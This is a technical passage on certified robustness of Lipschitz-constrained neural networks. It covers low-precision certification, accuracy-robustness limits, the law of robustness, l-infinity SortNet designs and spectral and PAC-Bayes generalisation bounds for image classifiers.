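Such differences can be dangerous if the network's author is malicious. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular order of additions or a particular precision, and all the verifiers they tested missed it. Murray's bound holds for any order of additions, so it should expose networks whose hidden behaviour depends only on that order. But a certificate for single precision does not cover the same network run in a lower-precision format.

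### Low-precision networks

The large networks in *LipNeXt* train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant bits, in which the numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. Their certificates can still be valid, because the norms of the finished weights can be bounded in higher precision, but the rounded matrices may no longer be exactly orthogonal. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks applies 96 orthogonal matrices in sequence, so if each norm were 0.1% too high, the product bound would be about 10% too high. Resetting the matrices after each epoch limits the errors that build up during training, but *LipNeXt* contains no rounding analysis and does not state the precision used for certification.

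Running the finished network in low precision is a bigger problem. Murray's bounds are useful only if $nu$, the number of inputs to a layer times the relative rounding error, is far below 1. In half precision, $nu$ is 1.5 for the CIFAR-10 network, so the certifier rejects that network, and it issues no certificates for the others. For the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which has 5,792 channels, $nu$ would be about 23 in bfloat16 and 0.0003 in single precision.

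Actual errors may be much smaller, because accelerators can add up 16-bit products in single precision, but Murray leaves that case to future work. For now, a LipNeXt certificate that covers rounding would require running the network in higher precision and extending Murray's analysis to the pooling layer, which computes square roots and so adds its own rounding errors.

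## Limits on accuracy and robustness under a Lipschitz constraint

Trained without generated images, the largest LipNeXt classifies 85.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while ordinary training easily reaches about 94%. Whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable depends on the distance between the classes, the noise in the labels, the size of the network and the norm used to measure the perturbation.

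A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy. The constraint can reduce accuracy only when the margins must also be large enough to certify a useful radius.

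### Separated classes

Two images of different classes that are less than $2\epsilon$ apart cannot both be classified correctly with a certificate at radius $\epsilon$. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether standard datasets contain such pairs. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance they found between images of different classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

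| Dataset | Closest pair, both in training set | Closest pair, one in test set | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. With these removed, every distance is more than twice the attack radius.

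Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{class }i),$$

and predict the class with the lowest score. By the triangle inequality, each score has Lipschitz constant at most $1/r$. For an image of class $y$, the score $f_y$ is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so $f_y$ is still the lowest. With the CIFAR-10 training distance, $r$ is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255.

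The proof uses the distance to every possible image of a class, including unseen ones. With only the training images, the formula becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which can be inaccurate even when the classes are separated. A CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from every training image of another class, but it may be further from the training images of its own class.

Tsipras and colleagues had earlier constructed a distribution in which accuracy and robustness do conflict. One feature agrees with the label most of the time. Each of the others is mostly Gaussian noise, with mean $m$ for one class and $-m$ for the other. Averaging the noisy features gives a very accurate prediction, but an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse it by shifting each of them by $2m$. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example overlap because Gaussian noise is unbounded, whereas the real datasets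 are separated.

But their measurements do not rule out such a distribution. Suppose 3,072 noisy features have standard deviation 1, and $m$ is 0.054. The average is then right 99.9% of the time, and a perturbation of 0.108 per feature is enough to reverse it. Yet in a sample of 50,000 points, the closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 3 apart in ℓ∞, so the sample would look well separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in finite datasets does not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on new images.

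### Why trained networks still lose accuracy

Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the loss in accuracy to the training objective. Take two classes with labels $y=\pm1$ and a 1-Lipschitz score $f$, and multiply the score by a factor $s$ before computing cross-entropy. For small $s$,

$$\log\big(1+e^{-s\,y f(x)}\big)\approx\log2-\tfrac{s}{2}\,y f(x).$$

Training then maximises the average of $yf(x)$, which is the certified radius, counted as negative for wrong predictions. The best score by this measure can be a poor classifier. Consider four points on a line:

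| Position | Label | Share of its class | Score $x-1.5$ | Zigzag score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 60% | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | 40% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 40% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | +1 | 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the classes are equally common, the straight line has a higher average than the zigzag, 0.7 against 0.5, but it is right only 60% of the time. Shifting it up or down leaves the average unchanged and can raise the accuracy to at most 80%. The zigzag has the same Lipschitz constant and classifies every point correctly.

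The zigzag certifies all four points at a radius of 0.5, half the distance between neighbours, but none at a radius of 1, where the straight line certifies 60% of the data. No classifier can both certify the point at 0 at a radius of 1 and classify the point at 1 correctly, so accuracy and certified robustness conflict once the radius exceeds half the distance between classes.

Larger values of $s$ favour accuracy. With a well-chosen loss setting, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using a small 1-Lipschitz network without residual connections. The experiments with fixed Lipschitz constants showed that such gains in clean accuracy can leave a network with hardly any useful certificates.

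The other part of the loss comes from generalisation. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the prediction under attack, and dropout switches off random neurons during training. The last column gives the steepest slope that a search found near each test image, averaged over the images.

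| Training | Clean accuracy, test | Under attack, training | Under attack, test | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

A network trained adversarially withstood the attack on 93.5% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. The network was therefore flexible enough to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen. For TRADES, dropout narrowed the gap between training and test images by 16 points, but 12 of those points came from lower accuracy on the training images.

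These networks had no built-in Lipschitz bound. Prach and Lampert worked mainly with 1-Lipschitz classifiers and reached a similar conclusion in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). They found that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

Even linear classifiers can need far more data to become robust than to become accurate. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers data that some linear classifier separates with a margin. For some of these distributions, the ordinary error after $n$ examples is of order $1/n$, while the robust error is at least of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the dimension. A robust classifier exists in all these cases, but the number of examples needed to find it grows with $d$.

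In high dimensions, smoothness alone guarantees little about how a classifier will perform on unseen images. Béthune and colleagues prove that the training loss of 1-Lipschitz classifiers converges to the test loss as the training set grows, regardless of network size. But they also bound the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For 1-Lipschitz functions whose scores must reach ±36/255 on images the size of CIFAR-10's, the VC dimension exceeds $10^{5000}$. A useful guarantee would therefore have to rely on more specific properties of the images or the network.

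### The universal law of robustness

Noisy labels add a further constraint, which depends on the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The training points are independent draws from one distribution, and the labels are numbers between −1 and 1.
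2. The labels are noisy, so that even the best possible prediction from $x$ has a positive mean squared error $\sigma^2$.
3. The parameters are bounded by a polynomial in $n$ and $d$, and the network's output depends on them in a Lipschitz way.
4. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that the values of any $L$-Lipschitz function concentrate around their mean with Gaussian tails of width about $L/\sqrt d$.

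If the network's mean squared error on the training set is at most $\sigma^2-\eta$, then with high probability

$$L\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. An error below $\sigma^2$ means that the network has fitted part of the noise.

The proof idea is simplest with random labels of ±1. By isoperimetry, an $L$-Lipschitz function chosen before the data cannot be close to 1 on a sizeable share of inputs and close to −1 on another. One of the two regions has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. Since about half of the $n$ points have each label, the chance that the function fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ bounded parameters behaves like roughly $e^p$ functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $L$ is at least of order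 $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. For a network with a million parameters,

$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000\times3{,}072}{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx12.4.$$

Reducing this to 1 takes about 154 million parameters, roughly the number of values in the training set. Bubeck and Sellke show that that many parameters are also enough for random inputs on a sphere. A sum of narrow bumps, one at each training point, fits all the labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant, and its parameters are the stored data. With fewer parameters, projecting the inputs to $p/n$ dimensions before fitting gives a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

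The law describes how the required constant scales with $n$, $d$ and $p$, but the figure of 12.4 is not a limit for a real network. The law assumes inputs of length about 1, whereas CIFAR-10 images on the usual pixel scale lie about 14 from the average image, which reduces 12.4 to about 0.9. The constants in the proof weaken the bound much further. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version. For this example, its lower bound on the constant is at most about 0.012 before the change of scale, even with the noisiest labels and a perfect fit.

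The right value of $d$ is also uncertain, because images occupy only a small part of pixel space. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would reduce 12.4 to 1.4. They speculate that robust ImageNet models might need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Their parameter estimate uses 14 million images. With the usual training set of 1.28 million, it falls to between $10^9$ and $10^{10}$. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, is already in that range but has a CRA of only 41.2% at 36/255. The law gives a size that is necessary but not sufficient, so this result doesn't contradict it.

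The law is compatible with the separation theorem, which assumes that every image has one correct label and puts no limit on the size of the classifier. The law doesn't apply if the labels contain no noise, or if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a way to avoid the law's conclusion, and note that it has helped robustness in experiments.

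### Later versions of the law

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness requires the bound on the parameters, and they show that the law fails without it for three-layer networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured a law for two-layer networks with no such bound. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026), Shmalo proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for Gaussian inputs and continuous piecewise linear activations.

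For deep networks, the general theorem replaces $p$ with $p$ times the depth. If $\bar B$ bounds the product of the layers' spectral norms (counting any norm below 1 as 1), $\log\bar B$ can replace the depth, so controlling the operator norms removes most of the dependence on depth.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) weakens the isoperimetry assumption by allowing any distribution on a bounded set. Peter summarises its two bounds as being of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ and $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 with a million parameters, these are 0.22 and 1.004, so little remains of the requirement for large networks.

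Peter assumes only exponential tails, which are heavier than Gaussian ones. The original rate still holds if $p$ times a logarithmic factor is at most about $61n$, but a smooth fit with $nd$ parameters far exceeds that limit. For larger networks the bound weakens to order $n\sqrt d/p$, a rate that Bubeck and Sellke had already noted. This bound rules out a smooth fit only below about $n\sqrt d$ parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter also constructs a distribution for which the weaker rate is the best possible when $p$ is very large. The number of parameters the law requires therefore depends heavily on the tails of the data, which nobody knows for natural images.

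Size alone does not make a model robust either. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues, who found that, by their measure of sensitivity, random features models are not robust no matter how many parameters they have.

### Perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ2 certificate of radius $\rho$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $\rho/\sqrt d$, or about $\rho/55$ for CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs of a similar limit for randomised smoothing, which cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates beyond a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10.

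The obvious alternative is to limit each layer's ℓ∞ operator norm to 1 and use 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each entry separately. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call this a standard Lipschitz network and prove that it cannot robustly represent even simple logical functions. The proof for logical OR takes only a few lines.

Let the data consist of the zero vector, labeled "no", and the $d$ standard basis vectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$, labeled "yes". Any two of these points are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a certified radius of ½ is possible in principle. For each neuron, we sum over all $i$ the absolute change in its value when the input goes from zero to $e_i$.

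For an entry of the input, the sum is 1, because only one of the vectors changes it. In a weight matrix with ℓ∞ operator norm at most 1, the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. The sum for a neuron in the next layer is therefore also at most 1, and a 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase it. By induction, the same holds for both logits. The changes in the lead of "yes" over "no" then add up to at most 2 over all $d$ vectors, so for at least one of them the lead changes by at most $2/d$. If the network classifies both that vector and the zero vector correctly, one of the two has a margin of at most $1/d$. In the ℓ∞ norm the certified radius is half the margin, so it is at most

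$$\frac{1}{2d}.$$

For inputs as large as MNIST images, with $d=784$, the limit is 0.0006 instead of ½. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant logical function that ignores the order of its inputs, including AND, majority and parity. They also show that a standard Lipschitz network approximating the maximum of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 must be wrong by at least $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2d}$ for some input, which is only slightly less than the maximum error of ½ from always answering ½. Using the absolute value as the activation doesn't help, although it is as expressive as MaxMin in the ℓ2 setting.

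An ℓ∞-distance network avoids the limit by replacing the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

$$\|x-w\|_\infty+b.$$

This neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ for any $w$, by the triangle inequality. If every entry of $w$ is $-c$ and $b=-c$, with $c$ large enough, the neuron outputs the largest entry of $x$. In the OR example, that is 0 for the zero vector and 1 for each $e_i$, so a threshold of ½ certifies every point at a radius of ½. Two layers of such neurons can represent any logical function. MaxMin networks can also do this, but for some functions they need a depth proportional to $d$, and those used in practice had at most four layers.

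SortNet generalises both designs. Each neuron adds its own biases to the inputs, applies an activation, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. To avoid sorting during training, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the weights $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$ for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. For non-negative values, the weighted sum then equals the expected maximum after independently setting each value to zero with probability $\rho$. For example, with $\rho=\tfrac12$ and the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.6. Training can therefore estimate the sum by setting values to zero at random and taking the maximum.

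On MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, SortNet reached a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 93.4%, while a MaxMin network with 97.0% clean accuracy reached only 2.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet had 54.8% clean accuracy and a CRA of 40.4%, compared with 35.3% for the highest entry in Lai and colleagues' list. At 2/255, the best version of SortNet reached 56.9%. COLT, which certifies an ordinary network with a mixed-integer solver, reached 60.5% but took about $10^5$ seconds to certify the test set, compared with eight for SortNet.

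The impossibility result covers only networks whose guarantee comes from limiting the norm of every layer. A plain ReLU network can compute the maximum exactly, because $\max(a,b)=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, and its true ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is then 1. The product of its layer norms exceeds 1, so the product bound cannot prove this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues expect that standard networks with tighter bounds could avoid the limitation their result proves, though each certificate would take more computation.

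### Global and local constants

How much a local constant can improve on a global one depends on the scores the network is trained to output. Suppose a two-class score must be 1 on all images of one class and −1 on all images of the other. If two images of different classes are only 0.2 apart, the global constant must be at least 10, so it certifies a radius of at most 0.1 for every image. For images at least 2 from the other class, a slope of 1 can be enough, and a local bound could certify a radius of 1.

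Using a global Lipschitz constant is not a drawback if the score can be small near the decision boundary, as a signed distance function is. Local bounds are useful for networks that have not learned such a score, but they require a separate calculation for each input.

A smaller local slope is also not always better. In the MNIST experiments of Yang and colleagues, the smaller network had an average local slope of 2.9 when trained with the strongest TRADES penalty and 8.8 with adversarial training. The TRADES version was less accurate under attack, at 93.7% against 97.2%. Its clean accuracy was also lower, because the penalty had reduced differences that the network needed to tell the digits apart.

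### Attacks outside the norm ball

Distances between pixel values are a poor measure of how similar two images look to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is imperceptible, but at a sharp black-and-white edge it can change a pixel's value by the full range of 1, far more than the usual ℓ∞ limits allow. A sticker on a road sign also exceeds these limits, because it changes a few pixels by large amounts. Conversely, an ℓ∞ limit can allow changes that destroy the image. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust at that radius.

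Yang and colleagues warn that ℓp perturbations cover only a small portion of possible attacks, and that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. The margin argument can apply to other distances, as it does to edit distance for text, but each distance needs its own Lipschitz bound.

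## Operator norms as a measure of complexity in generalisation bounds

The product bound on a network's Lipschitz constant also appears in generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a trained network can do on new data than on its training data. These bounds have roughly the form

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\frac{\text{complexity}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The complexity reflects how many different functions training could have returned, because a larger choice makes it more likely that one of them fits the training set by luck.

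The simplest measure of a network's complexity is its size. For a ReLU network with $N$ layers of $h$ neurons, the VC dimension is of order $N^2h^2$ up to logarithmic factors, which gives a complexity term of about $Nh/\sqrt n$. With ten layers of 1,024 neurons and 50,000 training images, this term is about 46. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

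A useful complexity measure has to depend on the trained weights, so a sharper count of parameters would not help. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image classifiers can fit randomly labelled training images perfectly. With ten classes, such a network makes no training errors but is wrong on 90% of new images. A bound that depends only on the architecture must hold for this network, so its complexity term must be at least 0.9, even when the same architecture is trained on true labels.

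### Rademacher complexity and covering numbers

To calculate the Rademacher complexity of a class of functions, draw a random sign $\epsilon_i=\pm1$ for each training input $x_i$, find the function that agrees best with the signs, and average over many draws:

$$\mathbb{E}\ \max_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i f(x_i).$$

A class with only one function scores 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of ±1 scores 1. For the linear functions $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le L$, the best match to the signs $\epsilon_i$ is $L\,\|\sum_i\epsilon_ix_i\|/n$. If no input is longer than $B$, the average over random signs is at most $LB/\sqrt n$, because the signed inputs partly cancel. This bound depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$ but not on the number of weights.

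For deep networks, it is easier to start with covering numbers. The covering number at scale $\epsilon$ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within $\epsilon$ of one of them on the training inputs. For example, at scale 0.1, the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover all constant functions with values between 0 and 1. A standard result, Dudley's integral, converts covering numbers at all scales into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

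### Spectral complexity

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measured the complexity of a network by the product bound times a correction factor. For a ReLU network without biases, their spectral complexity is

$$R=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^N\|W_i\|\Big)\Bigg(\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\frac{\|W_i-W_i^0\|_{\text{row}}}{\|W_i\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2}.$$

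The norm $\|\cdot\|_{\text{row}}$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of a matrix's rows, with one row per neuron. The reference matrix $W_i^0$ can be any matrix chosen before seeing the data, such as zero for a plain network or the identity for a residual one.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, every such network and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{share of training inputs with margin at most }\gamma\ +\ \tilde O\Big(\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big),$$

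where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Since this holds for every $\gamma$ at once, we can choose $\gamma$ after training. A small $\gamma$ leaves fewer training inputs with margins below it but makes the complexity term larger.

The same ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant determines the certified radius. If $L$ is the product bound and $r=\gamma/(\sqrt2L)$ is the radius certified at margin $\gamma$, the complexity term is the correction factor times $B/(\sqrt2\,r\sqrt n)$. Larger certified radii on the training set therefore give a smaller upper bound on the test error.

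The proof has three steps:

1. **Cover each layer.** For given inputs, an average of $k$ matrices from a finite list can approximate any weight matrix with a limited row norm. The error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt k$. The logarithm of the number of averages needed for an error of $\epsilon_i$ is therefore proportional to the square of (row norm × size of the incoming data / $\epsilon_i$).
2. **Propagate the error.** If the approximation entering layer $i$ is wrong by $e$, the output is wrong by at most $\|W_i\|e+\epsilon_i$, and ReLU cannot increase this. With $e=0.1$, a norm of 3 and $\epsilon_i=0.05$, for example, the error grows to at most 0.35.
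3. **Sum over the layers.** A cover of the whole network combines one choice per layer, so the numbers of choices multiply and their logarithms add up. Choosing the $\epsilon_i$ to minimise this sum for a given total error produces the exponents 2/3 and 3/2.

Dudley's integral then gives the Rademacher complexity. The factor $1/\gamma$ appears because the proof replaces the count of errors with a loss that falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin $\gamma$, and so has slope $1/\gamma$.

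Bartlett and colleagues also prove that, for the class of all ReLU networks whose operator norms have a product of at most $r$, the Rademacher complexity is at least proportional to $r$. Any upper bound for that class must therefore grow at least in proportion to $r$. They do not prove a matching lower bound for the correction factor.

### Margins with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, once with true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, while the ordinary ℓ2 norm of the weights did not. But the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off.

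This growth can occur without any change in the classes the network predicts. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, training can still lower the cross-entropy by scaling up the logits, which multiplies the product and the margins by the same factor. Dividing the product by the margin cancels this factor, and in the experiment it removed the growth.

Margins need the same correction. Raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but margins divided by the spectral complexity and the size of the data were clearly smaller for random labels. By this measure, MNIST was much easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, did not visibly change the normalised margins.

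### Adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a similar bound using PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a network drawn at random from some distribution. The complexity term depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from one fixed before training. If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, the first centred on the trained weights $w$ and the second on zero, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$.

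More noise therefore lowers the bound, but too much would change the predictions. Neyshabur and colleagues require that, with probability at least ½, the noise moves no logit by as much as $\gamma/4$ for any allowed input. The operator norms determine how much noise satisfies this condition. If the noise $U_i$ in each layer has spectral norm at most $\|W_i\|/N$, the output moves by at most

$$e\,B\,\prod_i\|W_i\|\ \sum_i\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|},$$

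where $e\approx2.718$. The spectral norm of an $h\times h$ matrix of Gaussian noise is of order $\sigma\sqrt h$, up to a logarithm. Inserting the largest allowed $\sigma$ into the divergence gives a complexity term of order

$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ \prod_i\|W_i\|\ \cdot N\sqrt{h\log(Nh)}\ \Big(\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, the PAC-Bayes bound is never lower than the spectral complexity bound with zero reference matrices, as both papers acknowledge. The two are equal if all rows have the same length and all layers have the same norms. But the PAC-Bayes proof is simpler, and others have since adapted it to accuracy under attack.

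The noise in this proof has the same size in every direction, although a network may tolerate large changes to some weights and only small changes to others. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the noise vary by direction. They start from a sensitivity matrix $A$ such that changing the weights by $u$ moves each logit by at most $\|Au\|$ for every allowed input. They then choose the noise to minimise an upper bound on the divergence, which puts less noise in the directions that $A$ stretches most.

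Different forms of $A$ give different bounds. If $A$ treats all weights in a layer alike, the factor $h\log(Nh)$ under the square root becomes $h^2$, which is worse for wide networks. If each layer has only as many directions that matter as there are classes, the factor becomes the number of classes, which is much better. Other versions cover convolutions and use the norms of the small filter instead of those of the large matrix.

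The low-rank version relies on the strong assumption that a single low-rank $A$ works for every image. For any one image, small changes to a layer's weights affect the logits through at most as many directions as there are classes, but different images generally involve different directions. Yi and colleagues note that each bound is valid only for networks whose sensitivity is compatible with the chosen $A$, and that other networks need the version that treats all weights alike.

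### Ten orthogonal layers

Consider a ReLU network with ten orthogonal layers of width 1,024, trained on 50,000 images. (The last layer would need only one row per class, but this changes little.) Suppose every training image has length $B$ and margin $\gamma=B$, so $B/\gamma=1$.

Every layer has spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1. Each row also has length 1, so the row norm of each matrix is 1,024. With zero reference matrices, the spectral complexity is

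$$R=\big(10\times1{,}024^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}=10^{3/2}\times1{,}024\approx32{,}400,$$

and dividing by $\sqrt{50{,}000}$ gives about 145. The PAC-Bayes version gives the same value, since the Frobenius norm of each layer is $\sqrt{1{,}024}=32$ and $10\times32\times\sqrt{10\times1{,}024}$ is also about 32,400. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes ten classes.

| Bound | Complexity term |
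|---|---|
| Parameter count | 46 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 145 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 145 |
| Yi and colleagues, all weights alike | 4,634 |
| Yi and colleagues, low-rank | 14 |

All of these bounds are vacuous, since even the low-rank figure is above 1. The low-rank assumption also does not hold for this network if the images span all 1,024 dimensions. Reducing the figure of 145 to 1 would take about a billion training images, which is 100 times the number of weights. Including the constants and logarithms from the PAC-Bayes proof would raise the PAC-Bayes figure to tens of thousands.

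Yet the network has strong robustness certificates. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so each training image has a certified radius of $B/\sqrt2$, or 71% of its own length. The contrast is wider with the earlier, more realistic CIFAR-10 figures. With a length of 14 and a margin of 0.2, $B/\gamma$ is about 70 and the complexity term is about 10,000, but the certificates are still valid.

The generalisation bound must hold for all networks with similar norms, so it includes a correction factor that accounts for how many there are. A certificate needs only the product of the norms because it concerns one network at one input. For a linear two-class score with $L=1$ and $B=\gamma$, the corresponding term is only $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx0.004$, and the rest of the 145 comes from the correction factor.

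Orthogonal layers are ideal for the product bound but are the worst case for the PAC-Bayes correction factor. The Frobenius norm of an $h\times h$ matrix is at most $\sqrt h$ times its spectral norm, and it reaches that maximum only if all singular values are equal, as they are in an orthogonal matrix. Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that their bound can improve on a parameter count only if the ratio of the two norms is well below $\sqrt{h/N}$. Here that threshold is about 10, while the ratio for an orthogonal layer is 32. A matrix with 102 singular values of 1 and 922 of zero would just reach the threshold, but it would map 90% of the directions in its input to zero.

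### Norm measures across trained networks

A vacuous bound could still be useful if it correctly ranked networks by how well they generalise. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set of 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks covered every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout. They trained each network to about the same cross-entropy, so that training loss could not be used to predict which would generalise better.

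The table gives each measure's Kendall rank correlation with the gap between test and training error. A value of 1 means the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, and −1 means it ranks every pair incorrectly. The path norm combines the products of weights along all paths from input to output. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, can raise the training error to 10%.

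| Measure | All networks | Only depth differs | Only width differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Product divided by margin | −0.57 | −0.91 | −0.18 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

Networks with higher spectral complexity thus tended to generalise better. Depth is part of the reason, because every extra layer with a norm above 1 raises the product, and the deeper networks in this set had smaller generalisation gaps. But the correlation was also negative for each of the other six settings. For example, more dropout reduced the gap but increased the norms.

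These results are compatible with the AlexNet experiments because Bartlett and colleagues changed the labels and datasets, and so the difficulty of the task, whereas Jiang and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed how they built and trained the networks. A measure can track the difficulty of a task without predicting which of two training methods generalises better. Jiang and colleagues also caution that they tested only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets. Norms that rank trained networks poorly may still work as training penalties.

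Averages can also hide failures of the better measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

The path norm is one of the measures that depend heavily on the optimiser. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with small changes to the training method that barely affected test error. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm was about 10⁵ for small training sets. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1, and at a tenth of that rate it was above 10⁵ for small training sets.

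One objection is that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, since the optimiser affects which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis accept this when the optimiser changes the network's predictions, but not when it only changes the scale of the weights. They recommend measures based on the function a network computes instead of its weights. But there may be no universal solution, because by their account *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) shows that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with far more parameters than data.

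### The limits of uniform convergence

The norm bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning that they hold for every network in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that the problem lies in this approach itself.

They first trained five-layer networks on MNIST with training sets of different sizes, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, and the bounds of both Bartlett and Neyshabur grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall to less than a third while the bounds rose more than sixfold. Using the initial weights as reference matrices did not prevent this growth, because the distance from them also grew with $n$. They trained these networks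 on one image at a time, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

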